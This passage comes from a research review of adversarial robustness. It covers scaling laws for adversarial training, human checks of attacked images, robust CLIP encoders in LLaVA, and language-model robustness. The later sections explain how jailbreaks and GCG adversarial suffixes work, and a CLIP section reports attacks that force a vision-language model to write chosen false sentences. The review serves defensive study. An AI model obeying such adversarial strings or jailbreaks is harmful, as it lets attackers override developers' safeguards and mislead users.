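If compute is always split in the best way, each doubling removes about 8% of the loss above the floor. The record network is about 10 points below the ceiling for existing synthetic images, so the next doubling would add about 0.8 points, and each one after that a little less. The table is calculated from the published constants and starts from the $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations used to set the record.

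| Compute relative to the 2024 record | Best existing synthetic images (FID 1.65) | Perfect synthetic images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| same | 73.7% | 78.3% |
| 2 times | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| 10 times | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 times | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| 1 million times | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

Perfect synthetic images would raise robust accuracy by as much as a nearly 200-fold increase in compute would. Even then, it would level off just below 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 700 million times the compute of their record run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. According to the formula, the network would have a few trillion parameters and need tens of trillions of perfect images of ten kinds of object.

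The next few doublings are much easier to predict than the plateau. The formula correctly predicted losses for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it, but the largest runs behind the fit used about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, so $10^{30}$ is an extrapolation by a factor of several billion. The plateau also changes with the formula, and a second one that treats data quality differently gives about 87%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which sets no floor on the loss. At $10^{25}$ operations with one of the better existing generators, the plain power law gives a loss of 0.50 (about 88% robust accuracy), while the other two formulas give 0.61 and 0.63 (about 80% and 79%). Bartoldson and colleagues call the results of the three approaches similar, but the gap of 8 or 9 points is about as large as the whole improvement since 2020.

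An earlier attempt at a scaling law came to an even less hopeful conclusion. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 and varied the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some of the models had a million synthetic images and the others had none. They sorted the runs by compute, took the best result at each level and fitted a power law:

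$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{compute}^{0.01}$$

Under this law, doubling the compute multiplies robust accuracy by $2^{0.01}$, or about 1.007. A model at 60% would gain 0.4 points. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, so that gain would take nearly twice the electricity. The exponent has only one significant digit, so extending the curve to estimate the compute needed for 90% would give a meaningless number.

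Both studies found that doubling compute now raises robust accuracy by less than a point, though they are not fully independent because one researcher worked on both. Debenedetti and colleagues' estimate is probably the lower one because they had little data. They found that extra compute helped much more when they trained with synthetic images, and that network size also mattered more. Bartoldson and colleagues had up to 300 times as many synthetic images.

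Training details also matter about as much as large amounts of compute. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published network that scored 63.58%. They used the same architecture, number of synthetic images, loss and training length, and checked their code carefully, but got only 59.92%. By the first scaling law, closing a 3.7-point gap near the current record would take about six doublings of compute.

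### Why robust networks need so much data

A network might fail under attack because it is too small to represent a robust solution, or because it was trained on too few examples to learn one. Prach and Lampert tested these explanations with networks designed so that their output never changes by more than their input does. If the correct class leads by a large enough margin, no change within the attack budget, here a small $\ell_2$ distance of 36/255, can alter the prediction. The share of test images with such a margin is the certified robust accuracy. It is a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy, whereas AutoAttack gives only an upper limit.

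Prach and Lampert trained these networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, training longer on the smaller ones to keep total compute the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points. Increasing compute alone helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. The 5-point gain applies to datasets of up to 50,000 real images and can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, the gains from more data had already levelled off.

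Networks at this scale had enough capacity. The same kinds of network could learn the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, with guarantees against changes much larger than the budget, but they did much worse on new images.

Another experiment by Prach and Lampert suggests why. They split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each one, and trained networks on subsets of them. Removing the first 512 directions left only about 2% of the variation, but a standard network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. With only the last 1,024 directions, which contain 0.02% of the variation, a standard network reached about 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A small change to the image can erase signals this faint, so a robust classifier can't rely on them.

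The 16 strongest directions contain about 72% of the variation. A standard network trained on only these directions memorised the training set but classified only 43% of test images correctly. Prach and Lampert also built a version of the dataset that left out the 17th to 512th strongest directions. Standard training reached 86% accuracy on it, while robust training reached only 35%.

CIFAR-10 contains faint patterns that a network can easily learn from 50,000 pictures, and these fit the definition of useful non-robust features. A network that can't use them must rely on stronger patterns, which are harder to learn. This is a good explanation of why extra images, even unlabelled or synthetic ones, have helped adversarial training so much.

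### Can any classifier reach 100%?

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if the attack sometimes changes what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. It got about 630 of these wrong even without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled every attacked image, then every original, and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

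On average, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images that had fooled the network. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also correctly label the other 7,371 test images, which the network had got right under attack, giving an estimated human accuracy of 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44% of the images that fooled the network right, but this is weak evidence of its own robustness because the attack targeted a different network.

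Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, one horse had come to look like a dog. The raters could not reliably recognise anything in the remaining invalid images.

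A budget of 8/255 is meant to be too small to change what people see in a picture, but on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels it evidently sometimes does. A classifier that judged every picture as people do would therefore lose points on this benchmark, and a perfect score would require it to answer "horse" when people see a dog. A score of 73.71% is better compared with about 90% than with 100%.

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%, but it also raises the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The network misclassified the other 1,902 images, or 19% of the test set, which people could usually still classify correctly. Invalid images can't explain those errors, but reliance on non-robust features could.

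The 90.46% figure is uncertain. There were only three raters, and as members of the team they knew the dataset well. They also did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they got only 85% to 89% of the originals right. So 3 or 4 of the 9.5 missing points may come from pictures that were hard to recognise even before the attack. On the other hand, it is generous to assume that people would get all 7,371 other images right.

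The highest possible score may also fall as networks improve. Earlier research, which Bartoldson and colleagues cite, found that adversarial examples fool people more often when they come from a more robust network, so better networks may face more invalid images. People might also score lower against an attack designed to fool them, since this one was designed to fool the network. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau of 89.8% is only weakly suggestive, because neither number is very precise.

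### A billion parameters and a billion images

CIFAR-10 is small, and synthetic copies of it may add less variety than new photographs would. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, applies adversarial training to web-scale data instead. Its method, AdvXL, reduces the compute needed by doing most of the training on shrunken pictures with only one or two attack steps, followed by a much shorter stage on full-size pictures with three steps. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked picture to its caption, using a fixed text encoder trained in the same way as CLIP's.

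The largest model, a vision transformer with a billion parameters, trained on about a billion captioned images and saw 5.12 billion samples in the first stage. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, it classified 71.0% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 59.6% for the previous best model, from Liu and colleagues in 2023. Part of the gain came from clean accuracy, which rose from 78.9% to 83.9%. The attack also succeeded less often, causing errors on 15% of the images the new model classified correctly without an attack, compared with 24% for the older model. If this rate had not changed, the higher clean accuracy would have raised robust accuracy to about 63%.

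Wang, Li and colleagues also varied model size, data and training length in smaller experiments. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers in increasing order of size. The researchers added ImageNet-21k and the web collections to the standard ImageNet training set of 1.3 million images. They measured robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Model | Added data | Samples seen in first stage | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
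|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k (13 million) | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k (13 million) | 789 million | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21k (13 million) | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
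| ViT-L | LAION (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With only the standard training set, moving from ViT-B to ViT-L added 2.2 points, but moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 and used more than three times the compute. With ImageNet-21k and longer training, that second step added 2.2 points. As on CIFAR-10, a larger network was worthwhile only with enough data to train it.

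More varied data helped on its own. Adding ImageNet-21k to ViT-L's training raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points with the same number of samples and the same compute. Training on about three times as many samples from that larger collection added another 2.2 points. In earlier trials, longer training on the standard set alone had brought diminishing gains. The web-scale rows differ in several ways at once, so they don't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. Model size still had some effect at the top of the range, where going from ViT-H to the billion-parameter model on the billion-image collection raised AutoAttack accuracy from 69.8% to 71.0%.

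From the first row to the last, compute grew 77-fold and robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points, or about 2.5 points per doubling. That is three times the return now expected on CIFAR-10, and Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation. The comparison somewhat favors ImageNet, because its perturbation budget is half as large and the larger runs also added new photographs. Still, it suggests that the CIFAR-10 curve is not a general law of adversarial training. Nobody has fitted a ceiling for ImageNet in the same way, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether their attacks produced invalid images.

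The gains also extended to attacks not used in training. AdvXL trains only against attacks that limit how much any pixel value can change. Wang and colleagues also tested it with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 75, which limits the sum of all the changes and so allows large changes to a few pixels. Accuracy was 70.4% under the $\ell_2$ attack and 46.7% under the $\ell_1$ attack, compared with 56.2% and 33.8% for the best earlier models trained in the same way. These improvements of 14 and 13 points are slightly larger than the improvement against the trained attack, but the model still misclassified more than half of the test images under the $\ell_1$ attack.

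These runs used adversarial training from the start. Another way to use large datasets is to start with a model that has already had standard pretraining, which raises separate questions.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than standard networks do, and papers on adversarial training rarely report how many more. Bunzel compared 186 RobustBench models with standard models on the same tasks.

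| Test | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Mean gap to a standard model of the same or similar design | Mean gap to the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The middle gap is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers the score, because the best standard models often have better designs or more data. It is only approximate because, for about half of the models, Bunzel could not find a standard score for exactly the same architecture and used the score of a related one. The averages also include many old or small models. Among the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models, the mean gap to the best standard model is 5.9 points, about half the average for all CIFAR-10 models.

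Scale and better data have reduced the accuracy that adversarial training loses on unaltered images. The 2024 record holder for robustness on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, compared with about 95% to 96% for standard WideResNets. But the best standard model of any design reaches 99.5%, so the robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

The same methods do much worse when there are more classes to tell apart. A WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images has a robust accuracy of 70.7% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture with the same number of synthetic images has 42.7%, the highest score on RobustBench's leaderboard for that dataset. That model's clean accuracy is only 75.2%, compared with 96.1% for the best standard model. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many real training pictures per class, so a network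 that can't use faint patterns has less information for distinguishing the classes.

Combining two networks recovers some of the lost accuracy on clean images. One system on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which mixes the outputs of a robust network and a standard one, reaches 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 69.7% under attack. This is 1.5 points better than the record holder on clean images and 4 points worse under attack.

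In the AdvXL experiments, by contrast, clean and robust accuracy rose together at almost every step. The largest model, trained on a billion images, reaches 83.9% clean accuracy, which is slightly above the 82.6% median that Bunzel gives for standard ImageNet models but 7 points below the best one. It still fails on 29% of the test images when an attacker has a budget of 4/255.

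## What does pretraining add to adversarial training?

Ordinary pretraining makes adversarial training work better, mainly by giving it a good starting point. The pretrained network is not robust itself, and pretraining it on more images has not helped further. The largest gains have come from using adversarially perturbed images during pretraining as well.

Pretraining can be combined with adversarial training in three ways that are easy to confuse. The first is ordinary pretraining followed by a full run of adversarial training. The second replaces the full run with a short robust fine-tuning, which takes much less compute. The third uses adversarial images from the start of pretraining.

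### Full adversarial training from an ordinary start

In an early study, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) pretrained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, attacking the images throughout, and then ran five epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR. This raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy barely changed. The result is not evidence for ordinary pretraining, because pretraining without attacks gave no substantial robustness. The ImageNet photographs did not need to show the same objects as the CIFAR images, since leaving out the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's accuracy by only about one point.

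Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, found that ordinary pretraining helps transformers. They ran 40 epochs of adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, starting from a pretrained ViT instead of random weights raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points. Pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21k did slightly worse than pretraining on standard ImageNet.

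The two results probably differ because the WideResNet was overfitting and the ViT was underfitting. Without pretraining, the WideResNet of Hendrycks and colleagues classified 100% of its attacked training images correctly but only 45.8% of the attacked test images, so it needed more data. The ViT, when trained from random weights, classified only about 30% of its attacked training images correctly. Pretraining fixed the underfitting but did not raise the ViT above the usual level. With the best recipe it reached 49.1%, about the same as a ResNet-50 with a quarter of the parameters.

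Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, come closer to isolating the effect of the starting weights, because they used the same ImageNet photographs for pretraining and adversarial training. They compared six small networks under AutoAttack at 4/255. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, robust accuracy was 4.5 to 9.9 points higher when the networks started from standard-trained weights than when they started from random weights. A small ViT with a few convolutional layers at its input gained the most, from 34.4% to 44.3%. Clean accuracy was also 4.9 to 8.4 points higher.

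But the pretrained networks had trained for longer in total. Later extending the adversarial training to 300 epochs added another 2.0 to 5.7 points, so a longer run from random weights might have closed part of the gap.

The standard-trained networks have almost no robust accuracy at these budgets, so they have no robustness to pass on, but they do have a low loss on clean images. A network with random weights has no useful features at first, and PGD can reverse the first weak ones it learns. Training may then progress very slowly, or the network may end up predicting the same class for every image, as the small networks of Mądry and colleagues did. A pretrained network already responds to edges, textures and parts of objects, and some of those features are presumably robust. Adversarial training can keep the robust features and reduce the weight on the rest, which should be easier than learning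 robust features from scratch.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues supports this explanation. Heavy augmentation, which blends, recolours and partly erases the training pictures, made adversarial training of a ConvNeXt from random weights fail. When training started from pretrained weights, the same augmentation added about 5 points.

Singh and colleagues also started from networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which changed robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. This is evidence against the benefit coming from robust features in the pretraining data, because more data should then have increased it. AdvXL did gain from ImageNet-21k, but it attacked those images during training. Extra images seem to reduce reliance on non-robust features only when they are attacked during training.

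### Short robust fine-tuning

Few people who download a pretrained model have the resources for a full run of adversarial training. They can instead attack the images while fine-tuning the model on a new task, but this can fail badly. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, with six ordinary pretrained networks on five tasks. When they attacked at 4/255 from the first epoch, a ConvNeXt with CLIP pretraining reached only 2.8% clean accuracy and 1.6% robust accuracy at telling car models apart.

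The attack delayed learning of the new task. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rose from the first epoch. Under attack at 4/255, accuracy took about 10 epochs to pass 5% on a set of varied everyday objects, about 25 on cars and more than 30 on aircraft. Final results were worse on the datasets with longer delays.

Ngnawé and colleagues therefore began with unaltered images and gradually increased the budget to 4/255. The ConvNeXt then reached 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy on cars, so its pretrained features had been useful after all. At this budget, the schedule raised clean accuracy in every case, but on dog breeds it lowered the robust accuracy of four of the six networks by 3 to 5 points.

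Another approach avoids this problem by not teaching a new task at all. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to keep giving its original outputs when someone attacks the image. They call the method FARE, and its loss for one image is:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

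Here $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $\phi$ is the copy being trained. The attacker alters the image $x$, within the budget, to find a $z$ that puts $\phi(z)$ as far as possible from $\phi_{\text{org}}(x)$. Training then reduces that distance. Because the attacker may also leave the image unaltered, a small loss guarantees that $\phi$ gives nearly the same outputs as $\phi_{\text{org}}$ on clean images too. Systems built on CLIP can therefore use $\phi$ without retraining.

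TeCoA, an earlier method from Mao and colleagues, instead used the names of ImageNet's classes for adversarial training. It needs labels, and its loss has no term to preserve CLIP's outputs for other subjects.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran FARE for two epochs on ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They then tested the encoder in zero-shot classification and inside LLaVA, a vision-language model that passes the encoder's output to a language model. The table gives average accuracy over 13 image datasets other than ImageNet and LLaVA's accuracy on questions about images.

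| Image encoder | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

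FARE is about as robust as TeCoA and keeps more clean accuracy, but it lowers clean zero-shot accuracy by 12 points at the larger training budget. The averages also combine very different results on individual datasets. Under attack at 4/255, the last encoder in the table got 74.4% on STL-10, which has ten broad object classes, but only 12.7% on car models and 2.6% on aircraft types.

Much of LLaVA's weakness was in its encoder. Images made to fool OpenFlamingo, which uses the same CLIP encoder with a different language model, also fooled LLaVA. These images cut LLaVA's captioning score to 25.5. The score measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. With the FARE encoder, it was 108.8, roughly its normal level.

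Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to force LLaVA to write one of six chosen sentences, such as a false warning about financial markets. With the original CLIP encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at 2/255. With the encoder fine-tuned at 4/255, none succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255, even after 10,000 attack steps. But forcing an exact sentence is much harder than causing some error, and LLaVA with the same fine-tuned encoder still gave wrong answers more than half the time under attack at 4/255.

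### Attacks throughout pretraining

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, put the attack into CLIP's own pretraining. Ordinary CLIP training compares every picture in a batch with every caption. Let $s_{ik}$ be the similarity between the model's outputs for picture $i$ and caption $k$. For one pair, the loss is essentially:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} \;-\; \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}$$

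The first term is small when picture $i$ is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch, and the second is small when the caption is closer to its own picture than to the others. The number $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from exact ones. In the adversarial version, PGD alters the pictures to maximize this loss, and training updates only the image encoder, as in AdvXL.

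Wang and colleagues trained their model, ΔCLIP, on about a billion web images with a mix of original and machine-written captions. Training used 5.12 billion samples at low resolution, then 512 million and 128 million at higher resolutions, with two to four attack steps. They compared it with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, using the same attacks and a budget of 4/255 for both.

| Test | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, attacked |
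|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.8% | 35.4% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 27.2% | 95.1% | 68.0% |
| Car models | 63.8% | 12.7% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Aircraft types | 22.0% | 2.4% | 40.3% | 30.4% |
| Satellite images | 18.2% | 11.1% | 37.8% | 5.0% |
| LLaVA, captions (score) | 106.8 | 52.8 | 120.1 | 100.1 |
| LLaVA, questions | 66.4% | 30.5% | 74.8% | 59.6% |

ΔCLIP is far more robust on everything tested except satellite images. TeCoA, which was trained on ImageNet's class names, came closer on ImageNet, at 42.5%, but scored only 8.5% on car models. Results were similar for answering questions about pictures under attacks of size 8/255, where LLaVA scored 20.7% with FARE and 41.1% with ΔCLIP.

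The most surprising result is for cars, where ΔCLIP loses less than 4 points under attack. The pictures evidently contain enough robust information to tell car models apart, even though distinguishing similar objects seems like the task where a model would most need faint patterns. FARE's failure on cars fits that expectation, but ΔCLIP's result does not.

Wang and colleagues suggest that short fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet, which has too little variety. The loss may also matter, because FARE trains the model to reproduce CLIP's original outputs, which presumably depend partly on non-robust features that the attacker can reverse. Training on captions doesn't require the model to match those outputs.

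The comparison does not isolate the effect of when the attacks start, because ΔCLIP is also a larger model, takes 336 by 336 pixel images instead of 224 by 224, was trained on more data, and used a perturbation budget of 8/255 in its last stage of training. Size and resolution probably explain only a few points of the 25-point gap on ImageNet. A similar increase in size added little in the AdvXL experiments when the data stayed the same, and Singh and colleagues gained at most 2.2 points by testing at a higher resolution.

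The amount of adversarial training differs much more. ΔCLIP was trained on about 5.8 billion attacked samples and FARE on about 2.6 million, a ratio of more than 2,000. ΔCLIP's advantage may come from attacking far more images, and more varied ones, rather than from attacking them from the start of training. FARE needs no labels, so running it on the same billion images would help separate the two explanations.

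Wang and colleagues say adversarial training often adds five to ten times the compute of ordinary CLIP training. It also lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers find hard, ΔCLIP scored 46.1%, while OpenAI's CLIP scored 77.5% at the same resolution. However, an ordinary open-source copy of CLIP, trained on a different web collection, scored only 46.5%, so the training data may explain much of that difference.

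### Does robustness survive adaptation to a new task?

Robustness carries over well when the encoder's weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues built LLaVA on ΔCLIP by freezing the encoder and training the rest of the system without attacks. Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP keeps 80% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet, and the LLaVA built on it keeps 80% of its question-answering accuracy and 83% of its caption score. With FARE, all three shares are between 46% and 50%. The measures differ, but the language model seems to be about as robust as its encoder.

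Results are similar when only a final layer is trained. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares several kinds of pretrained ResNet and reports that their relative vulnerability on ImageNet largely persists when a new linear layer adapts them to another task. This finding is weaker than the one for ΔCLIP, because a ranking can persist even if every model is easy to fool. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also leaves the pretrained model unchanged. It adds a robust autoencoder that processes each image first, and links the robustness of the resulting features to robustness on the later task.

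Ordinary fine-tuning that changes the encoder is a greater risk to robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports about 2,100 measurements of adversarial robustness from 231 models during fine-tuning with seven methods. As the models adapted to their new tasks, they learned non-robust features, gaining accuracy but losing robustness. The account of Ilyas and colleagues predicts this, because nothing protects the robust features once training no longer includes adversarial examples.

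Adaptation works better when the attacks continue, provided the starting model is already robust. Hendrycks and colleagues froze their adversarially pretrained features and trained only the last layer on attacked CIFAR-10 images. This gave 46.6% robust accuracy, slightly more than adversarially training the whole network from scratch. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a robust ImageNet model on attacked photographs of 102 kinds of flower and reached 54.8% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 84.0% accuracy on clean images.

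Wang and colleagues also attacked the images while training LLaVA, and let the encoder change slowly. When they started from ΔCLIP, this raised LLaVA's question-answering accuracy under an 8/255 attack from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5%. When they started from ordinary CLIP, the same kind of training produced an unusable model. Ngnawé and colleagues show that gradually increasing the attack budget can make training from an ordinary pretrained model work on classification tasks, so a different schedule might have helped here.

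Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, aim to protect many later tasks with a single robust tuning. They combine two adversarially tuned encoders with an ordinary one, and give more weight to whichever is more confident about an image. After adversarial tuning on CIFAR-10, the system averaged 55.0% on attacked traffic signs, compared with 17.2% for undefended encoders. Tuning on the traffic signs themselves raised the average to 74.9%, so much of the protection, but not all, carried over to the new task.

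These figures come from a fairly weak attack, in which the attacker worked from the public encoder and did not have the weights of the finished system. Undefended encoders still scored 52% on attacked STL-10 images in the same tests, whereas a white-box attack usually reduces a standard model's accuracy to almost zero. Robust tuning also accounts for only part of the gain. In one test on animal photographs, combining the three encoders without adversarial tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, and adding the tuning raised it to 74.7%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from using several encoders that the attacker had not planned for.

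## Do language models become harder to attack as they grow?

Larger language models are often harder to attack than smaller ones, but not on every task or against every attack. As with images, training on attacked inputs helps much more reliably than size does. Reasoning at length before answering also protects language models when their instructions are clear.

### What a non-robust feature would be in text

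An attacker can't change text invisibly, as they can with a photograph. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and swapping one token for another is visible. Researchers therefore replace the perturbation budget with other limits. The attacker may add a short string without changing the original text, or may replace some words with near-synonyms. A person can see these changes but would still give the same answer.

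A non-robust feature in text would then be a pattern of tokens that helps predict the right answer, but that one of these changes can turn into evidence for a wrong one. For example, a spam filter might learn that certain fragments of technical jargon are more common in genuine office mail than in spam. This may be true in the training data, but if a scammer pastes a few of those fragments under an advertisement, they become evidence for the wrong label.

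A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are readable requests with an invented excuse or a role to play, and they set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse harmful ones. People can usually see why such a request might work, since similar excuses work on people. A successful readable jailbreak is therefore evidence about the model's training goals, but not about patterns that people cannot perceive. Only the jailbreaks that use meaningless strings resemble the faint pattern on the panda, because people cannot see why either one works.

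The usual way to find such strings is a white-box attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It attaches a few arbitrary tokens to the text and uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would push the model towards the wrong answer. It then tries a batch of single-token replacements, keeps the best and repeats. This is roughly PGD for text, but the gradient is much less reliable here because it estimates the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a larger one. The finished string typically looks like a random mixture of word fragments, punctuation and code.

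### Do the strings work as features?

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether meaningless strings exploit a fault in one particular model rather than a feature of language. They used a search similar to GCG to look for garbled versions of ordinary sentences from which two small models could reconstruct the originals. They then gave the garbled text to other models, together with a normal question about its content.

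Five models that were not used in the search answered 80% of questions about invented facts correctly when given the text it produced, compared with 98% when given the original text. They scored only 54% with the text the search started from, which was the original words in shuffled order with stray symbols added. On simple arithmetic problems, they scored 54% with the text the search produced, 88% with the original and 27% with the starting text. The search therefore made the text more useful to models from several developers.

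Models could also learn from the garbled text. Duan and colleagues trained four models on garbled arithmetic problems and tested them on new ones. The models got 31.8% right, compared with 20.6% after training on the normal versions of the same problems and 11.9% when random tokens replaced the questions.

This resembles the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images with apparently wrong labels, but it is weaker evidence. The garbled strings still contain many of the original words, and Duan and colleagues found that models rely mostly on those. Performance was much worse when they excluded the original words from the search. In one version of the image experiment, everything a person could see indicated the wrong answer, but the garbled-text experiment has no equivalent. It shows that models can extract meaning from text that looks like noise to people, but not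 how much they depend on patterns with no readable content.

Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 54.7% on a mixed set of tests after learning to follow instructions from 1,000 garbled examples, and 55.7% after learning from readable ones. This small gap is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the model still scored 51.6% when the instructions were blank and only the answers remained. Most of the score therefore did not depend on the instructions.

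Larger models were better at reading the garbled text. Llama-3-70B answered 93% of the factual questions and 75% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 63% and 50% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model was also better at reading shuffled text, so the improvement may reflect a general skill at coping with noise. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that larger models stop responding to strings that people find meaningless.

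### The same attack on models of different sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of how size affects robustness. They used ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced the last layer of each model with one that chooses between two labels, which left the Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Then they trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task, without including any attacks.

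Two of the six tasks were judging whether an email is spam and whether a film review is positive. Two more were judging which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful and which was more harmless. The last two, which a short program could do, were checking whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer. Howe and colleagues attacked the models by adding a 10-token string generated with GCG. They also used random strings and BEAST, which builds a 25-token string one token at a time without using gradients.

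GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model on film reviews, but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam, and there was no clear trend on judging helpfulness. The differences between sizes were generally smaller than in Pythia, partly because the models covered a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset, which includes text written by larger models, also reduced the differences.

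Better accuracy on ordinary text does not explain the pattern. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, accuracy rose from 86% to 96% on film reviews and from 88% to 96% on word length, but the larger model was harder to attack only on film reviews. The word-length instructions tell the model to ignore everything after the second word, which is where the attack string appears, yet even the largest model did not learn to ignore it.

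These were also weak attacks. GCG ran for 10 rounds on reviews, spam and passwords, and for only two on the other three tasks, because Howe and colleagues wanted to avoid success rates of 0% or 100%, which would have hidden any differences. The figure of less than 20% is therefore not the worst that an attacker could do to the largest model. With more compute, attack success kept rising smoothly, roughly following a straight line of this form:

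$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

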